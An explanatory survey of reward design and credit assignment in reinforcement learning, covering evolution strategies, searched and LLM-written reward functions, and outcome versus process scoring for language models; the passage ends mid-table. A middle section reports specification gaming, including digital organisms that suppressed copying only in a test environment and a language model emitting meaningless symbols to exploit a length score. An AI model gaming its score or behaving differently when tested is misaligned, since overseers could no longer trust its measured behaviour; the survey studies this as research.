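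This result is consistent with the lock, which also gives one good or bad label per episode, because the logistic formula gives partial credit and the lock does not. Increasing z from −1 to 0 raises a history's chance of a good label from 27% to 50%, so the agent can learn from near misses. But increasing z from −10 to −9 raises the chance only from about 0.005% to 0.012%. The guarantee of Chatterji and colleagues therefore includes a factor that can be as large as e^B, where B limits the size of z. For the formula to approximate a lock, each digit would have to change z by several points. B would then grow with the number of digits, and e^B would grow exponentially.

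The table lists the conditions under which each guarantee avoids an exponential cost.

| Work | Source of histories | Objective | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | agent explores | sum | few states and actions |
| Jia and colleagues | fixed records | sum | records cover the steps of every candidate policy |
| Ren and Xie | fixed records | sum | records cover the steps of the best policy |
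| Chen and colleagues | agent explores | sum | good coverability |
| Chatterji and colleagues | agent explores | chance of a good label | few states and actions, small B |
| Ren and Xie | fixed records | other known rules | records cover the steps of the best policy, small κ and χ |

A designer can often avoid the need for exponentially many attempts by changing the feedback but not the objective. For example, the owner of a lock with a binary code may care only about whether it opens, but can still report how many digits of each guess were right. The number of attempts needed then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the code, instead of doubling with every digit.

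## Evolutionary search with a lifetime score

An evolutionary algorithm can improve a policy without identifying which steps contributed to its score. It makes many variants of the policy, runs each one for a whole lifetime, and builds the next set mainly from those that scored well.

### One round of evolution

Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with five rows and five columns. It moves right or down until it leaves the grid, collecting the points in each square it enters. A policy is a list of 25 moves, one for each square, and its fitness is the total number of points the agent collects by following it. The best possible total is 17. Here are five policies and the chance that the algorithm picks each one as a parent, which is proportional to its fitness.

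| Policy | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 13% |
| 2 | 9 | 15% |
| 3 | 17 | 28% |
| 4 | 11 | 18% |
| 5 | 16 | 26% |

The algorithm cuts two parents' lists of moves at the same place and swaps the ends (*crossover*). It also changes a few moves at random (*mutation*). Suppose one child gets its moves for the first column from policy 3 and the rest from policy 4. It scores 16, although policy 4 scored 11. Policy 4 had good moves for the middle of the grid but never used them, because it went straight down the left edge. The other child gets the remaining moves and scores 9, so it will probably leave few offspring.

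Real populations usually have 100 to 1,000 policies, and if the world involves chance, the algorithm averages each policy's score over several lives. The algorithm never identifies which move was responsible for a result. In the second square of the second row, the agent loses 5 points by moving down, and all five policies move right instead. A policy that moved down would tend to score less and leave fewer offspring, so the bad move dies out. Moriarty and colleagues call this *implicit* credit assignment.

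### A gradient from whole lives

An evolution strategy replaces parents and children with a weighted average. Let θ be the list of weights in a policy and F(θ) its score. The algorithm draws N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, from a bell curve. It multiplies each by a small number σ, adds the result to θ, and scores the altered copy. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the resulting estimate of the direction in which the score rises:

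g = (1 / Nσ) × Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) × εᵢ

The weights then move by αg, where α sets the size of the step.

Suppose the robot that feeds the cat has a dispenser that sometimes runs low, and two weights control when the robot skips a meal. A copy's score is the share of 20 simulated weeks in which the cat never misses two meals in a row. With σ = 0.1, four copies might score as follows.

| Copy | ε | Score F | F × ε |
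|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.2, −0.5) | 0.60 | (0.72, −0.30) |
| 2 | (−1.2, 0.5) | 0.40 | (−0.48, 0.20) |
| 3 | (0.4, 1.0) | 0.65 | (0.26, 0.65) |
| 4 | (−0.4, −1.0) | 0.35 | (−0.14, −0.35) |

The last column adds up to (0.36, 0.20). Dividing by 4 × 0.1 gives g = (0.9, 0.5), so with α = 0.1 the first weight rises by 0.09 and the second by 0.05.

This calculation doesn't use individual steps, so it needs no Bellman equation. The vet's rule is not a sum of Markov rewards on the robot's original states, but the algorithm needs only the number of weeks that satisfied the rule. It could also work with a policy-level objective. For example, each copy runs for 20 weeks, so the owner could score it by how little the number of meals varies from week to week.

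The algorithm maximises the average score of the altered copies rather than F(θ) itself, and this average changes smoothly even when F jumps. Suppose a policy succeeds only if a certain weight is above 2. With σ = 0.1, about 16% of the copies succeed when the weight is 1.9 and 31% when it is 1.95, so the scores can guide the algorithm towards a higher weight. At 1.5, about one copy in 3.5 million succeeds, and in practice every score is zero. Evolution therefore doesn't solve the problem of the combination lock, where near misses earn nothing.

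Evolutionary search with a lifetime score also doesn't supply a memory. If the solar robot can't take account of the charge it has already collected, evolution can't give it more than a 50% chance of reaching ten units.

### What a lifetime score leaves out

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto object in their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, that evolutionary methods discard useful information about which states an individual passed through and which actions it chose. Sutton and Barto accept that such details can be misleading, for instance when an agent mistakes one state for another, but expect that using them would make the search more efficient in most cases.

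In the grid example, *Q-learning*, a standard step-by-step method, keeps an estimate for every move in every square. An agent that reaches a familiar square by a new route can use its existing estimates for the moves from there. The evolving population keeps only its current policies and their scores. Once every policy moves right in a given square, the population holds no information about what moving down would do.

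Moriarty and colleagues respond with an example in which that kind of bookkeeping is harmful. An agent starts in a red or green room with equal probability. From either room it can enter a blue room. The two blue rooms are different, but the agent can't tell them apart.

| Room | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, entered from red | 3 | 1 |
| Blue, entered from green | −4 | 1 |

From green, the agent can also avoid the blue room and earn 0.75. Q-learning treats the two blue rooms as one state and averages their rewards, so left seems to be worth −0.5 and right 1. The agent therefore always enters a blue room, turns right and earns 1. It would earn an average of (3 + 0.75) / 2 = 1.875 if it turned left in the blue room after starting in red and avoided the blue room after starting in green.

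Q-learning can't settle on the better policy. If the agent entered only the first blue room, its estimate for turning left would rise to 3. Entering the blue room from green would then look better than taking 0.75, and the agent would lose 4. An evolutionary algorithm avoids this problem because it scores the three choices together. In tests with 50 policies, about 80% of the population consistently converged on the best policy, while Q-learning ended with the worse one every time.

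A third option is to let the agent remember where it started. It can then turn left after red and right after green, for an average of 2. Ordinary Q-learning can find this policy, so the example favours evolution only when the designer doesn't know what the state is missing or can't add it.

Long delays between an action and its reward can also favour evolution. A step-by-step method has to pass credit back through every step in between, whereas a lifetime score already includes the result. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, cite a 2019 theoretical analysis that compares how much trial and error is needed to search over random weights and over random actions. For weights, the amount grows with the square of the number of weights. For actions, it grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the horizon. The analysis therefore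 suggests that evolution suits small networks with long lifetimes.

Sutton and Barto have the stronger case when the state is informative and luck varies a lot from life to life. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trained agents to play a simulated volleyball game in which a beginner's score depends mostly on where the ball starts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used gradient-based method, learned the game quickly because it compares each result with an estimate of the usual result from that situation, which removes much of the luck. The evolution strategy failed when it compared copies that had faced different serves. It succeeded once Milano and Nolfi followed every serve with its mirror image, so that each side received the same serves.

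Evolution has other weaknesses outside a simulator. Moriarty and colleagues point out that a robot in a real warehouse would have to try hundreds or thousands of policies, some of them dangerous. They see the two approaches as compatible, though, and many of the evolutionary systems they survey also pass credit back from step to step.

### Rewards that suit only one method

Milano and Nolfi also tested whether a reward that helps one algorithm helps another. They trained simulated robots to walk, first with a reward for progress alone and then with an extra reward for staying upright. On two standard robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, the extra reward had opposite effects.

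| Reward | Evolution strategy | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | learns to walk | falls after a few steps |
| Progress and staying upright | stands still | benefits from the extra reward |

The likely reason is how each method explores. PPO adds random noise to every action, with a lot of it early in training, so the robot has to learn to balance despite the noise. A reward for staying upright helps it do so. The evolution strategy changes the policy's weights only at the start of each lifetime, so its robots can learn to walk without that reward. When staying upright is also rewarded, the strategy produces robots that stand still, because that is the easiest way to collect the reward.

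On a third task, an obstacle course, PPO, the evolution strategy and two other algorithms learned to walk without the extra reward, and all four covered less distance when it was added. As with the hungry agent of Booth and colleagues, comparing algorithms on a single reward function may only show which algorithm that reward suits.

Which method does better also depends on whether researchers give both the same number of steps or the same amount of computation. Milano and Nolfi describe a 2016 comparison on 12 control problems, in which a gradient-based method beat an evolution strategy on 11 when both had the same number of steps. A year later, *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* found similar performance on simulated robots and Atari games when the amount of computation was equal. An evolution strategy usually needs more experience, but each step takes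 less computation, and many computers can test copies at once while exchanging little more than their scores.

### Evolving language models

The 2019 analysis implies that evolution should work very poorly on a language model, which has billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues tried it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Their evolution strategy used just 30 altered copies of the whole model in each round. They gave PPO and GRPO the same number of graded answers and tuned both methods' settings separately for each model. The evolution strategy outperformed both on all seven models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights.

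*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two of the smaller models and got different results.

| Model | Experiment | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
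| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO's accuracy changed far more between the two experiments than the evolution strategy's did. This suggests that the evolution strategy's original lead came largely from weak GRPO runs, though the experiments may also have measured accuracy differently. Across four tasks and two models, Abdi and colleagues found that GRPO beat the evolution strategy in seven of eight comparisons, usually by about 4 points or less.

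Other results favor evolution strategies. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, an evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four tasks after 300 rounds, scoring 78.6% on Countdown to GRPO's 74.5%, though after 100 rounds it was still behind on chemistry questions. Sarkar and colleagues gave both methods the same hardware and time on Countdown, and the evolution strategy reached 35% while GRPO reached 23%. Neither method has a clear advantage in accuracy, and the winner seems to depend on the tuning and on what the experimenter holds equal.

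Sarkar and colleagues also made large populations practical. Randomly altering a 4,096-by-4,096 grid of weights normally takes about 17 million random numbers. They instead draw two lists of 4,096 random numbers and fill the grid by multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that at this size the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the random variation in the update, if the score is roughly linear near the current weights. Using populations of up to 1,048,576, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with only integer arithmetic, which is difficult with gradient methods. The model predicted text slightly better than a similar-sized model trained with gradients, but training it took around 180 times as much computing.

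Researchers still don't know why 30 copies can be enough. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) points out that so few samples seem unable to give an accurate gradient in a space with billions of dimensions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few directions may matter for the task. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) give a simpler explanation for some failures of even smaller populations. When answers are marked only right or wrong, two copies often get the same score, which gives the algorithm no direction to move in.

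None of these comparisons directly tests Sutton and Barto's objection, because GRPO doesn't use information about individual steps either. It gives every word of an answer the same credit, based on the final score.

### What changes when the score does not

A lifetime score gives an evolution strategy no information about weight changes that don't affect the score. In those directions, the average of 30 random changes is small but not zero, so the weights drift in a random walk from round to round. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* shows that the squared distance they travel grows with the number of weights and the number of rounds, and shrinks as the population gets larger. After training on four tasks in turn, the model's weights had moved 94 times as far as under GRPO.

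This drift may damage abilities that the score doesn't measure. Over the four tasks, the evolved model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, however, the evolved model improved by 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. When Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, its accuracy on an older common-sense test kept falling after the model had stopped improving at Countdown, and ended about 10% below its best.

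Moriarty and colleagues described a similar weakness in 1999. If an agent rarely enters a state, the move listed for that state hardly affects the agent's fitness, so mutations accumulate and the population can lose a correct move it had already found.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, doubt that drift causes the forgetting. They found that the larger weight changes, a small share of the total, accounted for the gains on the task, and that most of the rest had little effect. With suitable settings, their models largely kept their other abilities. They think overfitting to small training sets made the earlier models forget. Abdi and colleagues and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* both used 200 examples per task, so this explanation is plausible for both.

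Ba and colleagues also found that, with equal computation, GRPO gained more when models had one attempt per problem, and the evolution strategy gained more when they had 16 or 32. A model can do worse on one attempt but better over many. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the others, while a second has a 20% chance of solving any of them on each attempt. The first solves 50% however many attempts it has, while the second solves 20% with one attempt and about 97% with 16. After training on easy mathematics problems, GRPO did worse than the untrained model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights, and the evolution strategy typically did better with more than two attempts. Hayes and several colleagues had also worked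 on the original Countdown study, but Ba's group is separate.

In both cases the wider coverage was a side effect, because the models trained on the score for a single answer. A designer who wants coverage can reward it by treating 16 attempts at a problem as one history, with a fitness of 1 if at least one attempt is right and 0 otherwise. Sarkar and colleagues report that their method can optimise this kind of score directly.

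### High scores for the wrong behaviour

An evolutionary algorithm maximises the score it receives, which may not be what the designer wanted. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected examples from dozens of researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways to move around, and scored them by their average speed over a short life. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Falling gave them a high average speed because their lives ended soon afterwards. Over a longer life, a single fall would have raised the average less.

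In another case, an algorithm was supposed to repair a faulty program for sorting lists. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, but not whether they were the numbers from the original list. The algorithm produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms that copy themselves, and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the ones that had sped up. The population's copying speed kept rising anyway. Organisms had evolved that didn't copy themselves when they received the test environment's inputs, but copied quickly everywhere else. The score accurately measured behaviour in the test, but Ofria needed to know about behaviour outside it.

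With a lifetime score, the designer doesn't have to predict how per-step rewards will add up, but the score can still leave out part of the task. The robots that stood still had the opposite problem, because their score included a term that was only meant to help. That score was an ordinary sum of rewards, so this kind of failure doesn't depend on the form of the objective.

Qiu and colleagues argue that evolution strategies are less prone to exploiting a score than reinforcement learning is. They trained a model to give short answers, scoring each answer only by how close its length was to that of the shortest correct one, so a few meaningless symbols could earn full marks. GRPO sometimes produced such answers unless a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. The evolution strategy never did in their runs, even without a penalty. Their explanation is that an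 evolution strategy favours weights whose altered copies also score well, and a trick that depends on exact weights would stop working when they are altered. But a robot can stand still with many different settings of its weights, so averaging over altered copies gives no protection against that behaviour.

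## Using a fitness function to choose the reward function

Milano and Nolfi's simulated robots all had to learn to walk, but the reward function that worked best depended on the algorithm that trained them. A designer can deal with this by trying many reward functions, measuring how far each robot walks over its whole life, and keeping the reward function whose learners walk furthest. Singh and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2009 to explain how evolution could have given animals their rewards, and developed it further in their 2010 article.

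### One search inside another

In the inner search, an agent A learns from a reward function r for its whole life. In the outer search, the designer scores that life with the fitness function F, averages the scores over many lives, and compares the result with the results for other reward functions. The optimal reward function is

r\* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], where w ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), w⟩

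Here R is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to try, P is a probability distribution over worlds w, and ⟨A(r), w⟩ is the distribution of lives that agent A may lead in world w while learning from reward function r.

The history h includes the agent's early mistakes, so a reward function that slowly leads to perfect behaviour can have lower fitness than one that quickly leads to fairly good behaviour.

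Singh and colleagues require R to include a *fitness-based reward*, whose total over a life equals that life's fitness. The best reward in R must therefore do at least as well as this one, and the open question is whether it does better.

### Learning to play with boxes

The first experiment in the 2010 article uses the two food boxes, and an agent's fitness is the number of meals it eats. The boxes are in two corners of a six-by-six grid, and a closed box always contains food. After opening a box, the agent has one step to eat before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step.

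Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions on agents that used Q-learning. Each function gave a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. For lives of 10,000 steps, the best ones were as follows.

| Situation | Best fitness-based reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other one open | −0.005 | 0.2 |
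| Hungry, just opened a box, other one closed | −0.005 | 0.1 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open and one closed | −0.005 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.005 | −0.02 |

The best reward function rewards the agent for opening boxes, even though its fitness increases only when it eats. With the fitness-based reward, agents mostly waited beside one box for it to close, which takes ten steps on average. With the best reward, they ran back and forth between the boxes, which takes less time in most layouts. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't eat enough.

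In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes, so agents already knew the way to them when food appeared in them.

Psychologists call play and exploration *intrinsically motivated* because animals seem to do them for their own sake. Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution made these activities rewarding because they help animals survive and reproduce later. They see no sharp distinction between these rewards and the reward for eating, which also only predicts reproductive success.

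Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for people who write rewards by hand, since the hints such people add about how to reach a goal often backfire. An extensive search over reward functions can find hints that help, because it tests each one by its effect on fitness.

### A bird that keeps returning to the same spot

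In the second experiment, a bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. It plans as far ahead as necessary, but its model of the world assumes that its current observation contains everything relevant. The rewards had the form

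r = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is a bonus for doing something it hasn't done recently. These are the results for lives of 10,000 steps.

| Reward | a (eating) | b (novelty) | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
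| Best | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the fitness-based reward, the bird typically finds one worm and then gets stuck, because its model predicts food wherever it has found food before, but the next worm is never in the same place. The novelty bonus makes the bird search one corridor after another.

The gain in both experiments comes from making up for the agent's limits, which are a short life in the first and a faulty model in the second. It does not come from tasks that only a fitness function can express, because fitness in both experiments is a count of meals, which a per-step reward can express exactly. In the foraging world, the reward with the novelty bonus is more complicated than the fitness-based reward, because only the bonus depends on the past.

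The arrangement also works when F is not a sum, as with the vet's rule for the cat, because the outer search needs only a score for each life.

Potential-based shaping could not have helped the bird, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. The bird already follows the best policy according to its faulty model, so it would make the same choices and stay stuck. In the boxes world, shaping might speed up early learning, but it has the same effect as changing the starting estimates, which experience gradually overrides. The effect of a shaping reward for opening boxes could therefore fade before the food arrived.

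Shaping can help an agent whose only weakness is a short planning range, because the potentials can stand in for the value of places beyond that range. But shaping can't correct a model that predicts food in the wrong place.

### Which limits a different reward can offset

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that agents should often have different goals from their designers because agents have limits, and that the best goals depend on those limits. They conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goals.

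In one test, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A bird that can't plan at all moves at random whatever its reward is. A bird that plans eight steps ahead can always see how to reach the worm, so the reward for eating is all it needs. Between these extremes, the novelty bonus helped a great deal. In some cases, a bird with the bonus did at least as well as a bird without it that planned two steps further.

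Other tests gave the bird an inadequate view or model of its world. In one, it can't distinguish two squares in a dark room. With the plain reward for eating, it keeps entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. In another, a fan blows away from wherever the worm is, and the bird's model doesn't include this connection. The best rewards in these two worlds penalise the bird for going where its model predicts badly, so it takes the long way round.

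| Agent's limit | Worms per 1,000 steps, reward for eating only | With the best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the worm or remember where it has looked | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Can't distinguish two dark squares | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Doesn't connect the wind with the worm | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the unseen-worm world, the reference agent tracks where the worm could still be. It eats about 55% more than the forgetful bird with the best reward function, so a designer should supply the missing memory if possible. In the other two worlds, the reference agent takes the best route that avoids the trouble spot.

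Sorg and colleagues compared rewards on agents with conventional settings because finding the best settings was impractical. Better settings might have produced some of the same gains without a new reward.

### What the outer search costs

These results show that better rewards exist, but they don't account for the computation needed to find them. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) accounts for it by splitting the agent into two parts. One part searches for a good reward during the agent's life, the other plans with that reward, and both share a fixed amount of computing time per decision.

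On a small foraging grid, an agent did better by searching for a reward function when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, it did better by skipping the search and planning further ahead with the plain reward. In the board game Othello, the search nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest setting, but given the same total time, agents that searched still scored higher against a fixed opponent than agents that didn't.

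The effort of finding a good reward also matters less if many agents can use it. Sorg and colleagues tested this by swapping the best rewards for the dark room and the windy world. In the windy world, agents with the dark-room reward got 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, almost as many as with that world's own reward. In the dark room, agents did as well with the windy-world reward as with the one chosen for that room. The two worlds are very similar, though, and the agents had the same kind of model.

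### Rewards that a network learns

Trying every candidate reward function is practical only when there are few. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, showed how to improve a reward function through small adjustments while the agent is using it. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, extended this approach to rewards produced by a neural network. They measure fitness as the total task reward an agent collects over a life of many episodes.

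The network reads everything that has happened to the agent so far and outputs a reward, which the agent uses to update its policy. The researchers calculate how a small change in the network would have changed those updates, and therefore the agent's later success. They then adjust the network to increase lifetime fitness. Following this effect through thousands of updates would take too much computation, so they follow it through a limited number and use a second network to estimate the agent's score for the rest of its life.

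In one task, three objects have fixed values within each life. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward encourages a new agent to try A and C, then to keep returning to the better one. It discourages B throughout. In another task, the values of A and C swap every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward starts to penalise the agent for choosing its current favourite, so the agent adapts faster to the swap. A reward network given only the current step did much worse.

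A learned reward can also work for agents that differ from those it was trained with. The reward learned by Zheng and colleagues was still useful when they reversed the agent's controls, gave the agent four extra diagonal moves, or replaced its learning algorithm with Q-learning. This is encouraging because Booth and colleagues found that hand-tuned rewards often suit only one algorithm, but Zheng and colleagues tested their reward only in small grid worlds. RL², which carries over a trained policy instead of a reward, did better when the agent was unchanged, because each new agent has to learn from scratch with the learned reward. But the RL² policy did badly when the controls were reversed.

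### Rewards that a language model writes

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, use the definition from Singh and colleagues but have a language model, GPT-4, write each reward as a short program. The search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. PPO trains a policy on each one.
3. The fitness function scores the policies, for example by how often they succeed.
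4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its score and a record of how each term in the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

For each task, the search tries 400 rewards over five runs of five rounds each. The resulting rewards matched or beat those written by experts on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The experts had an advantage because the PPO settings had been chosen to suit their rewards.

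On 20 of the tasks, which involve a pair of robot hands, fitness is either success or failure. A policy that never succeeds by chance learns nothing from such a score, so the written reward has to guide it. The outer search has a similar problem, because a single fitness score doesn't show GPT-4 which reward term to change. When Ma and colleagues removed the record of individual terms, the average score on the other nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

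Later systems mostly change how the language model searches for reward functions. REvolve keeps a population of them and combines them. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises them into a search tree. *R²E* (2026) gives copies of the language model different roles, on the grounds that earlier methods explore poorly because they only draw samples from the model. CARD saves training time by first checking whether a new reward function ranks stored successful histories above failed ones.

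*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of these methods on 21 robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Each method could train 40 policies per search, except CARD, which used about a tenth as much training. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, but no other method was consistently ahead of the rest. The study also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training.

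The number of rewards a search tries varies widely. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) compares methods at 72 or 128 rewards per search. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a Eureka-style search with GPT-6 Astra that tries four. Both papers set these budgets to make comparisons fair, so the budgets don't show how many rewards a designer needs.

It is also unclear how much repeated revision adds. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 rewards beat a single round of 32. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 16 rewards did about equally well on seven of ten robot-arm tasks whether they were generated in one round or several. On three of the harder tasks, a single round did worst. Revision therefore seems to help mainly when the first attempts don't solve the task.

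Two other findings from this study fit the earlier work on agent limits. The researchers used a modest learning algorithm on the arm tasks because a stronger one solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward. They also measured how far the best reward in each round was from the one written by the benchmark's designers, on a scale where 0 means that both favour the same policies. For most methods on the arm tasks, the distance was about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Five rounds of search improved what the agents learned but did not reduce this distance, and rewards closer to the designers' reward did not produce noticeably better policies.

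This approach requires an existing fitness function, as *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out about Eureka. RDA, one of the six methods, instead uses a model that can interpret images to rate pictures of the robot at work. An improved version of RDA, which also had no access to the benchmark's score, ranked above all of the other five methods except REvolve.

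### When the agent follows the reward and fitness suffers

The agent learns from r, so it will pursue r even where this lowers F. The outer search rejects rewards that lead to this in the worlds it samples, but it can't test rewards in worlds it doesn't sample.

Suppose a new worm always appeared immediately where the bird in the corridors had just eaten. Eating at every step would earn the bird a reward of 0.147 per step, because immediately repeating an action brings no novelty bonus. Walking a ten-step circuit without eating would earn about 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89 per step. The reward function that was best in the original world would therefore make the bird spend most of its time walking instead of eating, despite an endless supply of food. The real birds that sit on oversized eggs have a similar problem, because they follow a preference that presumably served them well where it evolved.

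An agent may also fail to pursue the reward function r. *Reward Function Design* notes that many agents judge their plans by learned estimates of value rather than by the reward function itself. Training makes these estimates approximate the reward, but they can diverge from it in unfamiliar situations. An outer search that measures fitness in such situations would detect bad behaviour there, whether the reward function or the estimates caused it.

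The fitness function may be wrong, and then a better search for reward functions doesn't help. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, once with a reward function chosen using the fitness function and once with a reward function revised after comments from a person. A large majority of 20 viewers preferred the second runner, which was slightly slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

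*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives more serious examples. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the two researchers who watched them judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then hand-wrote policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. The benchmark's score was therefore at fault, not only the rewards the agents had learned from.

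In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Such a force is hard to see on video, so a judge that only watches recordings could easily miss it. A designer who wants the search to avoid such policies needs to measure the force and include it in the fitness function.

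## Scoring outcomes or steps when training language models

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. Because the state includes the whole history, any score for a finished answer is a Markov reward given at the last token. The tasks that were inexpressible in earlier sections are therefore not a problem here.

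Engineers still have to choose how to assign credit. In *outcome* scoring, a finished answer gets one score, which all its tokens share. In *process* scoring, a person or a program scores each step of the reasoning separately. The same choice arises for agents, which work in *turns*. In each turn, the model writes a message or a command, and its environment replies.

An agent's state is less complete than a puzzle solver's. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) points out that an agent sees only part of its environment, so its success may depend on facts missing from the text.

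### Four answers to one question

GRPO, the gradient-based rival of evolution strategies in an earlier section, normally uses outcome scores. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times, and an answer scores 1 if it ends with 408 and 0 otherwise. GRPO gives each answer an *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

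| Answer | What the model writes | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | makes a slip, notices it and corrects it, ends with 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them up to 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | multiplies the wrong numbers | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | guesses | 0 | −0.58 |

The method then adjusts the model's weights. For each token, let ρ be its new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage. In the version that Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, use, the model maximises the average over all tokens of

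min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. Suppose both limits are 0.2 away from 1 and a token had a probability of 0.50. If the token is in answer A, raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.60. If it is in answer B, lowering it helps until it reaches 0.40. The limits stop one lucky answer from changing the model too much.

GRPO therefore reinforces the slip in answer A and discourages the two correct multiplications in answer B. Over thousands of answers these errors tend to cancel, because correct steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. But when all four answers get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

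### Evidence from mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two approaches, using school mathematics problems. Training on final answers alone led to about as many right answers as training on human judgements of each step, and it needed fewer labels. But getting the steps right required either step labels or a learned reward model whose outputs resembled them. The best systems cut the share of wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of right answers that rested on faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

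A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a gap in final answers too. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to competition problems. A model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model picked one solution per problem.

| How the solution was picked | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most common final answer | 69.6% |
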